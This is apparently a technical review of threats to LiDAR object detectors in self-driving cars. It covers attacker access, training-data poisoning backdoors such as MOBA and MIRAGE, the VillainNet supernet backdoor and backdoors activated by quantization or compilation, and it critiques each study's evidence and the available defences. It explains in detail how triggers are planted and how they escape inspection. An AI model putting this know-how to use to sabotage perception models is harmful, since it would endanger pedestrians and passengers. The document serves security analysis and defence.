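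An attack described as "black-box" can also assume a good deal of knowledge. Parsons and Li's attacker never sees the victim's model, but they tune his surrogate model on car samples from KITTI, the dataset also used to train the victim's model. Under NIST's definitions, access to data with the same distribution as the training data is a common grey-box assumption. If a carmaker trained its model on a private dataset, an attacker would have to do without that data or record similar scans himself.

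The last two rows of the table matter most for the woman on the crossing. A threat model that omits the tracker, a second sensor or the planner can support a claim about the detector but not about a collision. Such gaps are common. About three quarters of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed proposed no defence or only one against a specific attack, and most tested their attacks on recorded data or in simulation.

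Omissions are less misleading when a paper lists them. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) states that its small test vehicles used a single camera without sensor fusion, drove at 1 to 2 metres a second under controlled lighting, and had no special defences. Readers can therefore see that the results may not hold for a robotaxi at 50 km/h.

### Four hard cases

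An owner who opens his own car's computer out of curiosity has the same access as an attacker, even though he does not share an attacker's goal. The threat model still has to include that level of access, because no protection on the chip can detect motive. If he publishes the model's weights, he gives white-box knowledge to anyone who wants it. If he installs a modified detector because he dislikes sudden braking, he endangers pedestrians without meaning to. "Running an unapproved model" therefore belongs among the goals in the threat model, alongside "injuring someone".

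A badly labelled dataset can produce the same detector as a poisoned one. If tired annotators often skip people pushing wheelbarrows, the detector may learn to ignore them. This is a quality fault rather than an attack, so it falls outside NIST's taxonomy. Inspecting the finished model may not reveal whether the fault was deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless the defender makes further assumptions about the attack. Records of who labelled what are more likely to show this, and tests with wheelbarrows would expose the fault in either case. An attacker who exploits the weakness by sending someone across the road with a wheelbarrow commits evasion, even if the flaw was accidental.

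Heavy rain, fog and snow can disrupt LiDAR data, as Kim and Kaur note, and rain may hide an object as completely as an attack would. Engineers can measure how often rain causes a missed detection and judge the risk from that rate. This method fails against an attacker who, unlike rain, has a goal and adapts to the car's defences. The attacker can search for the situation in which the detector performs worst and then repeat it. Someone who sprays water in front of the sensor is an attacker, although the physics is the same as for rain. Someone who waits for a wet night because his roadside object works better then is also an attacker, and tests in dry weather alone would not reveal his attack.

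The fourth case is a researcher who extracts a model from a wrecked car to find out why it hit someone. Her method may be identical to a thief's, and in NIST's terms it is model extraction. She counts as an attacker if the threat model treats the manufacturer's trade secret as the asset to protect, but she may be helping if that asset is the safety of people on the road. A manufacturer could remove the need to break in by giving accident investigators an authorised way to examine the model. Her copy would still need protection from theft.

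### How strong an attacker to assume

Some researchers argue that threat models should assume an attacker with extensive knowledge and access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends assuming that the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model, because secrets leak and a defence that depends on them can fail suddenly. Vassilev and colleagues similarly justify studying white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case.

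Researchers have repeatedly published defences that worked against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. The NIST guide describes how one team bypassed 10 methods for detecting manipulated inputs and another defeated 13 defences by adapting its attacks to each.

Many attacks use gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the model's error. The developers of a defence called Sabre argued that attacks without gradients lay outside their threat model. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) replies that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so a white-box threat model includes everything a black-box attacker could do. The argument is sound, but it concerns only what the attacker knows. A detector that withstands a white-box attacker at the roadside may still have learned a backdoor from an annotator who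 knew nothing about its weights.

The opposing school argues that results that assume attackers have implausible access distort priorities. Its best-known statement is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients. The NIST guide describes one of their cases, a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples the detector was uncertain about, they found 100 that attackers had manipulated to fool it, using simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

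Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that all six attack types they examined were possible in practice, but that research often overestimated what attackers could do. Studies of poisoning assumed that attackers could alter unrealistically large shares of the training data, and studies of black-box evasion and model theft assumed that they could make unrealistically many queries. The survey covered many industries and recruited partly through personal contacts and social media. It measured the access that organisations grant, not the access an intruder could gain by breaking in.

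*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) says that researchers usually attack stand-alone models and require changes too small for a person to notice, while a real attacker has to get past a whole system and can make more noticeable changes. Both points apply to LiDAR. The tracker and the other sensors make an attack harder than tests of the detector alone suggest. But passengers in a robotaxi don't inspect the point cloud, so an attacker can use an odd-looking object as long as nobody removes it from the roadside.

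It is doubtful how far the evidence about real attackers applies to cars. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, partly because outsiders have no white-box access and cannot easily query them. A car's owner, however, has physical possession of the model on the onboard computer. The owner may still prefer a crude method, as many attackers seem to, judging by the web-page case, but lack of access would not be what prevents a gradient attack.

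The two schools are partly answering different questions. One is whether a defence works, which engineers should test against the most capable plausible attacker, including one who has the model's weights. The other is how to divide a budget among label review, key storage and sensor checks. That requires knowing how likely an attacker is to get each kind of access, which the success rate in a white-box experiment does not measure.

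### Evidence for an access assumption

Grosse and colleagues suggest adding cost to the threat model, on the view that attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the cost. An assumption about access can then be checked, because it specifies how much money and time an attacker would need to gain that access. The evidence for these assumptions differs by the attacker's position.

To assess the threat from a data contributor, the manufacturer can count how many people are able to add scans or edit labels and what share of the dataset each can access. An annotator who handles 1 per cent of the scans would need several accomplices or another means of access to carry out an attack that requires 5 per cent. The manufacturer can also plant errors and measure how many the reviewers catch. A similar audit of a training contractor would show who can change the code or the compiled file without a second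 person's approval.

Claims about a car's owner should be demonstrated on hardware used in cars on the road. *Beyond Crash* assumes that an attacker can obtain the weights because he knows the victim's make and model. Knowing these tells the attacker which car to buy, but he must still extract the weights from it. The voltage-glitching experiments on NVIDIA's Tegra X2 provided only part of the evidence needed, since they did not extract a detector from a car.

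The strongest evidence for a remote-intruder threat model comes from documented break-ins and authorised penetration tests. Hallyburton and colleagues cite an attack on an internet-connected Jeep that gained control of several of the vehicle's systems. This attack makes remote access to a car credible in general, but to show that an intruder could replace a detector, a tester would have to get from the network connection to the model file and past the signature check.

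If the attacker is a sensor supplier, the useful facts are who writes the firmware, who signs it, and whether the carmaker inspects it before installation. If the attacker is a passer-by, the threat model can assume he has access to a public road, but it needs evidence that his equipment and timing are realistic. A test should record how close he had to stand, how long he needed a clear line of sight, and whether his method worked on a moving car.

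All of this evidence becomes outdated as hardware and suppliers change. A new chip can block an attack route that worked on the old one, and a new labelling firm or sensor supplier can open another, so the manufacturer has to recheck its assumptions about attackers' access after each change.

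## Attackers who can add or alter training data

An attacker who can change some of a detector's training scans may never need physical access to a car. Crude poisoning makes the detector worse at everything, and ordinary tests would show it. A backdoor is harder to find because the detector performs normally until the trigger appears.

### How a few scans plant a backdoor

An attacker who can add training data could make a detector miss pedestrians who pull a certain kind of suitcase. The attacker collects scans of people with such suitcases, deletes the boxes around these people and mixes the scans into the training data. Training then penalises the detector for drawing boxes around people with the suitcase, while thousands of ordinary scans still train it to draw boxes around pedestrians. Only the suitcase distinguishes the two groups, so the training algorithm can reduce its error on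 both by adjusting the weights until the suitcase lowers the pedestrian score. Accuracy on other scans drops little because few of them contain the suitcase.

Let f be the detector with weights θ, x a scan and y its correct boxes. Let x′ be a scan with the trigger in it and y* the boxes the attacker wants. His goal is f(x) = y on clean scans and f(x′) = y* when the trigger is present. Chaturvedi and colleagues write the training problem that leads to this behaviour as

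min over θ of E_clean[ L(f(x), y) ] + E_poison[ L(f(x′), y*) ]

where L measures how far the detector's boxes are from the labels and E is the average over the clean or the poisoned scans. The first term keeps ordinary test scores high, and the second teaches the hidden behaviour. The developer solves this problem for the attacker simply by training on the mixed data.

The formula describes dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker writes y* into the training labels. A clean-label attacker cannot do this, so he attaches the trigger to objects already labeled y*, such as cars, so that the detector learns to associate the trigger with cars. He later attaches the trigger to a pedestrian. The attack works only if the detector also applies the association to people.

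An attack can succeed with only a handful of poisoned scans, partly because the detector trains on each one repeatedly. In Parsons and Li's experiments, the detector went through its training data about 40 times, so it processed 16 poisoned scans about 640 times in total.

### Where doctored scans can enter

Recording and labelling LiDAR data is expensive, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), describe how developers save on it. Some download public datasets such as KITTI and nuScenes, some collect recordings from the users of self-driving cars, and some pay an outside service to do the training. (The first author, Yan Zhang, is not the Zhang of the 2025 review of sensor attacks.)

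An attacker's powers depend on where the data come from. Anyone who redistributes a public dataset can alter both scans and labels, and every developer who trains on that copy inherits the changes. Car users who upload recordings usually draw the bounding boxes too, according to Zhang and colleagues, so one person controls both the scan and its label. An annotator at a labelling firm receives finished scans and normally cannot add points to them, but can look for scans that already contain a suitable object, such as a person with a suitcase, and delete or shrink its box. A contractor who trains or converts the model can plant a backdoor by changing the code or the weights, without poisoning any scans.

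### From isolated objects to a car on the road

The first backdoor attacks on point clouds targeted networks that assign one label to an isolated object, such as a chair or an aeroplane. In *A Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang and colleagues (2021) added a compact cluster of points to training samples to fool such networks. They worked only with digital data. A road scene is harder to poison because it contains many objects, and the detector has to output the position, size and heading of each.

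Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to detectors a year later. Their attacker wants a self-driving car to hit the vehicle ahead, and the trigger is an everyday object on that vehicle's roof. They used a surrogate model to search for the spot on the roof where the object changes the detector's internal features most. They then added the object to cars in 14 per cent of the training scans and deleted those cars' bounding boxes.

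In tests on KITTI, a ball with a 40-centimetre radius at the chosen spot hid 92 per cent of cars from PIXOR, a bird's-eye-view detector. At random places on the roof, it hid 74 per cent. With only 2 per cent of the scans poisoned, the attack still hid more than half of the cars. The same method hid 83 per cent of cars from PointPillars and 63 per cent from VoxelNet.

The group also tested the attack with real vehicles, putting a cargo bag on the roof of a parked Honda and driving a car with a 64-beam LiDAR towards it, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. The poisoned detector missed the Honda in 96 per cent of 187 scans, and in 95 per cent of 256 scans when the Honda was moving. The misses occurred at distances where a car in city traffic has to brake, and they persisted from scan to scan, so a tracker would be of little help.

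The test does not establish the risk to a real fleet, because it involved one target car and one detector, with no cameras or braking system, and the attacker knew the detector's architecture. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how often an unpoisoned detector misses a car with a bag on its roof, so it is unclear how much of the 96 per cent comes from the poisoning.

### MOBA and the physics of a reflective sign

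Chaturvedi and colleagues disguised their trigger as a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window because they wanted something flat and inconspicuous, rather than bulky like a cargo bag. A flat sign adds little shape to a point cloud, so their attack, MOBA, relies on how brightly the sign reflects the laser. The attacker adds a simulated sign to the training scans and uses a real one on the road, and the simulated sign must resemble the real one as the sensor records it.

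A polished surface reflects light in one direction, so a strong echo reaches the LiDAR only if the surface faces it. A rough surface scatters light in all directions and returns a weaker but steadier echo. Chaturvedi and colleagues scored materials by a weighted sum of the two effects, with 0.2 for mirror-like reflection and 0.8 for scattering. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment, scored highest at 0.26, ahead of aluminium (0.21), copper (0.20) and paper (0.17).

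To simulate the sign's brightness, they used the Oren–Nayar model of rough surfaces. The full model needs the angles at which light arrives and leaves, which a recorded scan does not contain, so they averaged over all angles and obtained

R ≈ (ρ/π) × (A + 4B/3π)

Here ρ is the share of light that the surface scatters, and A and B depend only on its roughness. For the titanium dioxide paint, ρ is 0.95, A is about 0.70 and B about 0.38, which gives R ≈ 0.26. The number of simulated points also falls with distance, as it does for a real object.

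The averaging assumes that light is equally likely to leave the surface in every compass direction. A LiDAR detects only the light that returns along the path it was sent, so the formula probably understates the echo. This seems to matter little in practice. When the group gave the simulated points random brightness values instead, the success rate on one detector fell only from 95.9 to 91.8 per cent. The material scores did not predict the field results well. Aluminium ranked second by score but came last on the road, with 37 per cent, behind three signs printed on ordinary paper.

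Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned 15 per cent of the training data, or about 557 of KITTI's 3,712 training scans, and changed the labels by either shrinking the box around the car or removing it. They then recorded about 500 pairs of LiDAR scans and camera images of a real car with the sign, at various distances and angles.

The headline success rate of 93.5 per cent is the average over four detectors in the shrinking attack. It ranges from 90.2 per cent for PointPillars to 95.9 per cent for MVX-Net, which combines camera and LiDAR data. The paper defines success in this attack by how much the box shrinks, so the figure is not the share of cars that vanished. The planning software can still brake for a car whose box is too small, though it may misjudge the gap. Attacks meant to remove the box altogether succeeded in 95.3 per cent of cases on VoxelNet but only 58.3 per cent on MVX-Net. MVX-Net's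 use of camera data may explain the difference, but two detectors are too few to establish that.

The success rates may also come from fewer cases than the size of the field dataset suggests. Many of them equal a whole number out of 49 (47 out of 49 is 95.9 per cent, and 45 out of 49 is 91.8), so each may be based on about 50 cases. If so, the results for modelled and random brightness differ by only two cases.

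Chaturvedi and colleagues report that MOBA beats earlier attacks by more than 41 per cent on average. To compare like with like, they reran the earlier attacks with their own flat sign. Zhang's method then scored between 34 and 43 per cent, far below the 96 per cent it had reached with a cargo bag. The comparison shows that a flat sign needs careful simulation, but not that bulky triggers fail on the road.

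### MIRAGE and its controls

Parsons and Li tried to plant a backdoor without changing any labels. They first trained a surrogate detector on nuScenes and on cars from KITTI. They then adjusted the positions of 250 points until the surrogate reported a car wherever the cluster appeared. They copied each point in the cluster four times and added the result to one car in each of 16 of the 3,260 training scans (0.5 per cent). Finally, they used this data to further train a PointPillars model that had already completed its normal training.

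To test the backdoor, they placed the cluster on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists in other KITTI scans. They counted a misclassification when the correct box disappeared and a car box appeared within 3 metres. This happened to 63 pedestrians and 83 cyclists, which gives the published rate of 73 per cent.

As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with an unoptimised random sphere of the same number of points. The table gives the results for both triggers in per cent.

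| Detector and object | Trigger | Became a "car" | Vanished | Total disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, pedestrians | Random sphere | 29 | 71 | 100 |
| PointPillars, pedestrians | MIRAGE | 63 | 37 | 100 |
| PointPillars, cyclists | Random sphere | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| PointPillars, cyclists | MIRAGE | 83 | 15 | 98 |
| PointPillars, average | Random sphere | 42 | 58 | 100 |
| PointPillars, average | MIRAGE | 73 | 26 | 99 |
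| SECOND, average | Random sphere | 56.5 | 27.5 | 84 |
| SECOND, average | MIRAGE | 47.5 | 27 | 74.5 |

On PointPillars, optimising the trigger raised misclassification from 42 to 73 per cent but did not disrupt more detections. The random sphere is arguably more dangerous to pedestrians, because it made the detector miss 71 per cent of them, compared with 37 per cent for the optimised trigger. If the detector mistakes a pedestrian for a car, the planning software still has an obstacle to brake for.

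Parsons and Li put the random sphere into the training scans too, so the comparison measures the benefit of optimisation but not the effect of poisoning. Measuring that effect would require showing the same sphere to a detector trained on clean data, and they report no such test. Their other experiments suggest that a dense sphere of points on top of a pedestrian may hide her from almost any detector, poisoned or not. When they varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 per cent (only three scans) to 15 per cent, the total share of disrupted detections changed far less than the share of misclassifications. If the sphere does hide pedestrians without poisoning, part of the measured effect is evasion, which needs no access to the training data.

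Accuracy on clean scans fell by 6.1 points, from 63.6 to 57.5. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of this to the additional training, because the starting model had none and the random-sphere version lost even more, 7.7 points. Their explanation is plausible, but both versions trained on poisoned scans, so separating the effect of poisoning from that of additional training would require a version trained further on clean scans. Either way, a developer who compared the new model with the previous one would notice the six-point loss and might not release the new model.

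The evidence that the attack transfers to other detectors is weaker. For SECOND, a voxel detector, Parsons and Li enlarged the trigger and poisoned 10 per cent of the scans, 20 times the share they had used for PointPillars. They also scored the attack more generously, counting a car box if it appeared within 5 metres and treating a pedestrian as missed unless the detector's box fitted more closely than before. Even so, the random sphere caused more misclassifications than the optimised trigger, MIRAGE, when they counted car boxes with a confidence of at least 0.1. When they raised that minimum to 0.5, MIRAGE did better than the random sphere, but it still misclassified only 25.5 per cent of the pedestrians and cyclists, compared with 8 per cent for the sphere.

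Nobody has built the trigger. The cluster starts out as a ball 2 metres across, wider and taller than the pedestrian it is meant to disguise. Parsons and Li inserted the same 1,000 points at every distance, whereas a real object returns fewer points the farther away it is. They propose a frame of small reflectors that a person could wear as a backpack or mount on a bicycle. But the device they illustrate is about 40 centimetres wide, and in their tests misclassification stayed low for every trigger with a radius of 90 centimetres or less. Small triggers mostly made objects vanish, and it is again unclear what an unpoisoned detector would do.

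The 73 per cent figure also comes from a single training run with one of 360 combinations of poisoning rate, trigger size and point density. The best combinations reached 83 per cent, but Parsons and Li chose this one because it needed fewer poisoned scans. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of the result is chance.

The paper's threat model describes an attacker who inserts doctored scans into the dataset, but its conclusion describes one who cannot submit any data and only places an object where a recording vehicle will pass. The experiments match the first description, because the researchers added the points to the files. For the second attack to work, scans of a real object would have to survive the carmaker's selection, and the attacker could not control how many of them end up in the training set.

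### Would altered labels survive review?

Parsons and Li disagree with Chaturvedi and colleagues about altered labels, and the disagreement depends largely on what reviewers notice. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for both sides. They concede that a clearly visible car without a box is easy to spot, so they designed a second version of their attack.

This version leaves every real car and its box unchanged. It adds clusters of points that resemble a car to the detector but not to a person, attaches the trigger to them and gives them no box. The detector learns to treat car-like features as background when the trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues showed 50 such scans, with 213 fake vehicles, to 50 people recruited online and asked them to find all the vehicles. Only 13.5 per cent of the observations recognised a fake vehicle. On the road, this version hid the Honda with the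 cargo bag in 94 per cent of scans, almost as often as the version with deleted boxes.

Parsons and Li classify the work of Zhang and colleagues as dirty-label, which fits the first version but not the second. They also list the work as black-box, although its attacker knows the detector's architecture.

The survey is limited because its participants were not trained annotators and were asked to find vehicles. Reviewers asked to look for strange clusters of points might have done much better. They might also notice MIRAGE's poisoned scans, which have correct labels but each show a car with a large ball of points on it. Checking the labels alone would not reveal the attack. Parsons and Li did not ask anyone to review their scans.

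For a reviewer looking for poisoned scans, their share of the training set may matter more than whether their labels were altered. A reviewer who inspects 100 random scans from the MOBA training set would see about 15 poisoned ones, and a simple automatic check for cars of impossible size could find the shrunken boxes. A random sample of 100 scans from the MIRAGE training set has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one poisoned scan. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the reviewer would have to inspect about 550 of the 3,260 scans, and would still have to recognise the trigger.

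These figures come from a small dataset. In a collection of a million scans, 0.5 per cent is 5,000, which is many for an outsider to add unnoticed. None of these studies tested whether an attack on a collection that large needs the same share of poisoned scans or only the same number.

### Does generated data dilute the poison?

Developers often enlarge a small dataset with synthetic samples. They can generate these with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces samples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Some researchers expect a GAN to clean a poisoned dataset, because it mainly reproduces common features and poison is usually rare.

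In *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026), Lazrag, Hammi and colleagues tested this expectation at poisoning rates of up to 40 per cent. They slightly distorted training samples, kept the correct labels, and trained classifiers on datasets of equal size with and without GAN-generated samples. The poison survived the augmentation, spread into the generated data and disturbed the classifiers' decisions. They point out that earlier, more encouraging results came largely from photographs, and that one of the earlier methods checked the data before augmenting it.

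The study used only two classes from ModelNet, a library of 3D object models. Its samples contain no road or other traffic, and their points do not thin out with distance. The attacker aimed to lower accuracy on clean samples, so the experiment does not show whether a GAN would preserve a rare trigger. At 40 per cent, the distortion is also a common feature of the data, so a GAN could be expected to reproduce it.

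Lazrag and colleagues also estimate the consequences for a vehicle. They draw a graph that links the training data to object detection and then to the car's decisions, and assign each link a probability that damage passes along it. The estimate depends on those probabilities and does not replace a driving test. Developers should check a dataset before augmenting it, because augmentation may multiply any corrupted data it contains.

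### Defences against poisoned data

Provenance records, together with signed files, protect against doctored copies of a dataset. They also let a developer who finds a problem remove one contributor's work and retrain the model. They do not reveal poisoned data that was already in the original dataset, or an object that the attacker physically placed by the road. None of the attack studies measured how much protection such records give.

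Data filters search the training set for samples that stand out. A common method records a network's internal activity for each sample and looks for a small group that differs from the rest. Parsons and Li argue that such filters would struggle with MIRAGE because the labels match the objects, the trigger takes up a small part of a busy scene, and most filters are designed for one label per sample, while a scan has many boxes. They also considered searching for compact, very bright clusters but expected too many false alarms from traffic signs, which saturate the sensor in the same way. These arguments are reasonable, but Parsons and Li did not run any filter on their poisoned scans.

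Some filters run in the car and remove suspicious points from each scan before detection. Most were developed for isolated objects with a few thousand points, while a driving scan has around 100,000. They can also remove a distant pedestrian, who may return only a few scattered points that look like noise. Xiang and colleagues showed that an attacker can shape a cluster of points so that it passes such filters.

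Trigger search is a way to check a finished model for backdoors. For an image classifier, a defender can calculate the smallest pattern that switches the output to a given class, and an unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. Parsons and Li did not try this on a LiDAR detector, because a 3D trigger can have almost any shape, size and position, and the detector outputs a set of boxes rather than a single class.

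A simpler search may be enough for the physical triggers tested so far. Zhang and colleagues found that their backdoor also responded to objects it had not been trained on. A detector poisoned using a cargo bag as the trigger missed 76 per cent of cars with a cardboard box on the roof and 76 per cent with a suitcase. Moving the trigger by 10 to 30 centimetres made little difference. In the MOBA tests, ordinary paper signs set off the backdoor about half the time. This tolerance makes the attacks practical, but it also means a tester does not have to guess the exact trigger. A manufacturer could place a range of common objects on and beside cars, cyclists and pedestrians and compare the detection rates with those of the previous model. This test would miss a trigger that does not resemble any of the objects used.

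Retraining on trusted data tries to remove a backdoor rather than detect it. Ordinary clean scans may achieve little because they do not contain the trigger, so training on them may not change the model's response to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore added correctly labelled scans of cars with various objects on their roofs, equal in number to the poisoned scans. With a mixture of balls, cylinders and boxes of random size, the attack's success rate fell from 94 to 77 per cent. With only boxes, which more closely resemble the cargo bag used as the trigger, it fell to 72 per cent. The attack therefore still succeeded in most cases, even when the defender had guessed the trigger's general shape. The group did not test adding more scans, nor did they remove the poisoned ones, which a developer with good provenance records might be able to do.

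## Attackers who train, compress or compile the model

An attacker who trains the model can plant a backdoor without changing any scans or labels. The attacker can also make the backdoor depend on conditions outside the scans, such as the number of bits the car's chip uses to store each weight. Someone who only converts the finished model for the onboard computer can do some of this too.

### Who handles the model before release

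An early concern was that an outside firm hired to train a model could plant a backdoor in it. *BadNets* (2017) describes a traffic-sign detector that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carries a small trigger, such as a yellow square. On images without the trigger, its average accuracy was only marginally lower than that of a detector trained without the backdoor, so a customer who checked only accuracy would probably have accepted it.

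Developers who train their own models often start from weights that someone else published, and those weights may contain a backdoor. Some file formats for weights can also carry code that runs when a developer opens the file.

Attackers can also tamper with the model through the conversion software. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who publish malicious packages under names that resemble legitimate ones, service providers who tamper with customers' models, and employees who replace part of a tool. It cites an attack on Python software that compromised over 170,000 users, and a 2024 case in which an intern at ByteDance allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system. These incidents make such access plausible, but neither involved cars.

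The build server, which converts the model and packages it for release, is valuable to an intruder because the manufacturer signs its output.

### Supernets and VillainNet

A supernet is a large neural network that contains many smaller ones, called subnetworks, which share its weights. The software runs a subnetwork by using only some of the layers and part of each. A car could use a large, accurate subnetwork while driving slowly in a storm and a small, fast one at higher speed in clear weather, without loading a second model. Training a supernet can take more than 1,000 hours on a graphics processor, so organisations often share pretrained ones.

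In principle, a backdoor is easier to find when subnetworks share weights. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) first poisoned a supernet in the ordinary way, by adding a black square to 10 per cent of its training images. The backdoor then worked almost every time in virtually all subnetworks, so a tester could have found it by checking almost any of them. When the group trained only one subnetwork on the poisoned images, the backdoor still spread to many others.

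Their own method, VillainNet, confines the backdoor by training two subnetworks at each step. The target subnetwork processes images with the trigger, and the training code penalises it unless it outputs the attacker's label. A randomly chosen subnetwork processes the same images, and the code penalises it unless it outputs the correct label. The combined penalty is

δ × L_random + p × L_target

where L_random and L_target are the two penalties and p is a constant, 3 in the main experiments. The distance δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the two subnetworks differ, for example in the amount of computation they need. A subnetwork that is very different from the target therefore learns to ignore the trigger, while a similar one may keep part of the backdoor. This lets an attacker aim at a group of subnetworks, such as the slow, accurate ones that a car might use in storms.

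The attacker has to know the supernet's architecture and the rules the car uses to select subnetworks. He also has to control the training, through a shared pretrained model, a job at the company or malware on its servers.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested 24 combinations of supernet, dataset and target subnetwork. The backdoor's success rate in the target ranged from 75.0 to 99.9 per cent, and it was at least 99 per cent in half of the combinations. In most of the other subnetworks they checked, the success rate stayed close to chance. But the backdoor sometimes worked outside the target, and in one test it succeeded 72 per cent of the time in the largest subnetwork.

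To estimate how many random draws a tester would need to detect the poisoning, the group drew 1,000 random subnetworks from each of 12 poisoned supernets. They counted a subnetwork as detectable if its success rate was more than two standard deviations above the unpoisoned average. Between 4 and 67 of each 1,000 qualified, so a tester would need between 15 and 250 draws on average to find one, depending on the supernet. The mean across the 12 supernets is 66 draws, compared with one draw after ordinary poisoning.

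A real search could be harder than this suggests, because the group measured success rates with the trigger, which a tester would not know. In one of the 12 cases, none of the sampled subnetworks output the attacker's label more than 8.5 per cent of the time, yet 66 counted as detectable. The figure of 66 is also only an average. If one subnetwork in 66 is detectable, a tester needs about 200 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

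A carmaker, however, has no reason to pick subnetworks at random, because its own software determines which ones the car can run. If the carmaker allows only six, six tests cover them all, although each test still has to include something close to the trigger.

### What the hijacking claims rest on

Georgia Tech made much broader claims in a January 2026 press release, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*. It said that VillainNet gives attackers control of the targeted vehicle, that they could hold passengers hostage and threaten to crash, and that the flaw can affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI.

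The experiments support none of these claims. Both supernets were image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. The datasets were CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and GTSRB, which contains pictures of German traffic signs. The trigger was a coloured square added to the image files. The researchers did not test LiDAR data, a 3D detector or a vehicle, and they state that they did not try the attack on any production system. The self-driving car in a storm is the paper's example of how someone might use the method. A wrong label can lead to a wrong manoeuvre, but it does not give an outsider control of the car's steering.

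The measurements appear sound. Oygenblik reports in *VillainNet presented at CCS 25* that the conference's evaluation committee awarded the work its badge for reproducible results. It is still unclear whether the method would work on a LiDAR detector.

### Backdoors that appear after quantization

An attacker who controls training can choose weights so that rounding them during quantization changes the model's behavior. For example, a layer might have an INT8 step size of 0.1 and contain a neuron that lowers the pedestrian score whenever its output is above zero. Two of the neuron's inputs equal 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The neuron takes the weighted sum of these two inputs and subtracts a threshold of 0.05.

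| Version of the model | First weight | Second weight | Output with trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.16 | −0.14 | −0.03 | None |
| INT8 | 0.2 | −0.1 | +0.05 | Pedestrian score falls |

Neither weight changed by more than 0.04, but the neuron now responds to the trigger. Without the trigger, its output is −0.05 in both versions. A real attack spreads such changes over many weights.

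To find suitable weights, the attacker adds terms to the training problem. With f for the full-precision model, f_Q for its quantized version, x and x′ for inputs without and with the trigger, y for the correct output and y* for the attacker's, a typical version is

L(f(x), y) + α L(f(x′), y) + β L(f_Q(x′), y*)

The first term keeps ordinary accuracy high. The second trains the full-precision model not to respond to the trigger, and the third trains the quantized model to respond to it. The constants α and β set the relative weights of these goals.

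*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) reports that, on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 9 to 29 per cent of triggered images at full precision and on 96 to 100 per cent after quantization to 4 bits. Cars more often use 8 bits, which leave less rounding error to exploit. However, a replication in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) found success rates above 90 per cent at 8 bits, while the backdoor stayed inactive at 32 bits.

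An attacker can exploit a model's conversion without performing it. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), the attacker supplies the full-precision model, and the victim activates the backdoor by converting it with a standard tool, TFLite or PyTorch Mobile, at default settings. The paper assumes that any victims who check for backdoors will inspect the full-precision model.

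Inspecting the quantized model can still miss a backdoor if the detection tools were designed for full precision. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five defences against an ordinary backdoor on two image datasets. Their detection rate was only 20 per cent at full precision and fell to zero at INT8, while the backdoor still worked more than 99 per cent of the time.

Changing the quantization method can disable these backdoors, because they depend on particular rounding errors. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that even minor changes can be enough. A manufacturer could therefore choose its quantization settings after the contractor has delivered the model and keep them confidential. This might suit a LiDAR detector, because engineers often have to retrain it or leave some layers at 16 bits to preserve accuracy. This defence can fail, because some later attacks transfer across quantization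 schemes, according to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026). That paper proposes removing the backdoor with task arithmetic, which treats a learned behaviour as a set of changes to the weights and subtracts them.

### A conversion tool that rounds maliciously

Chen, Zhang and colleagues developed QURA, an attack that starts with a clean model and plants a backdoor during quantization. A quantization tool can round each weight up or down. Tools usually round to the nearest value, but some legitimate ones deviate from this to preserve accuracy, and QURA does so to plant the backdoor.

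In the example above, suppose an honest developer's weights are 0.14 and −0.14. Nearest rounding gives 0.1 and −0.1, so the trigger has no effect. If the tool instead rounds the first weight up to 0.2, still moving each weight by less than a full step, the neuron's output with the trigger rises to 0.05 and the pedestrian score falls.

QURA makes this choice layer by layer. It uses the weights that matter little to normal accuracy to strengthen the backdoor, and the remaining weights to recover lost accuracy. The malicious code needs only the calibration samples that the developer already supplies, and the attacker never has to see the model. On VGG-16, an image classifier, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy fell by 0.8 per cent.

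An attacker who manipulates rounding can change a model's weights more when they are stored in fewer bits. Rounding can move a weight by almost one step, and a 4-bit step is about 18 times as large as an 8-bit one for the same range of values. In a preliminary experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that manipulated rounding separated clean from triggered images clearly at 4 bits but much less at 8. INT8 models, the usual kind in cars, may therefore be harder to attack this way.

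### Backdoors that a compiler activates

Even a compiler that nobody has tampered with changes a network's results slightly, because computers round after each operation and the compiler changes the order of operations. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100 because each sum rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

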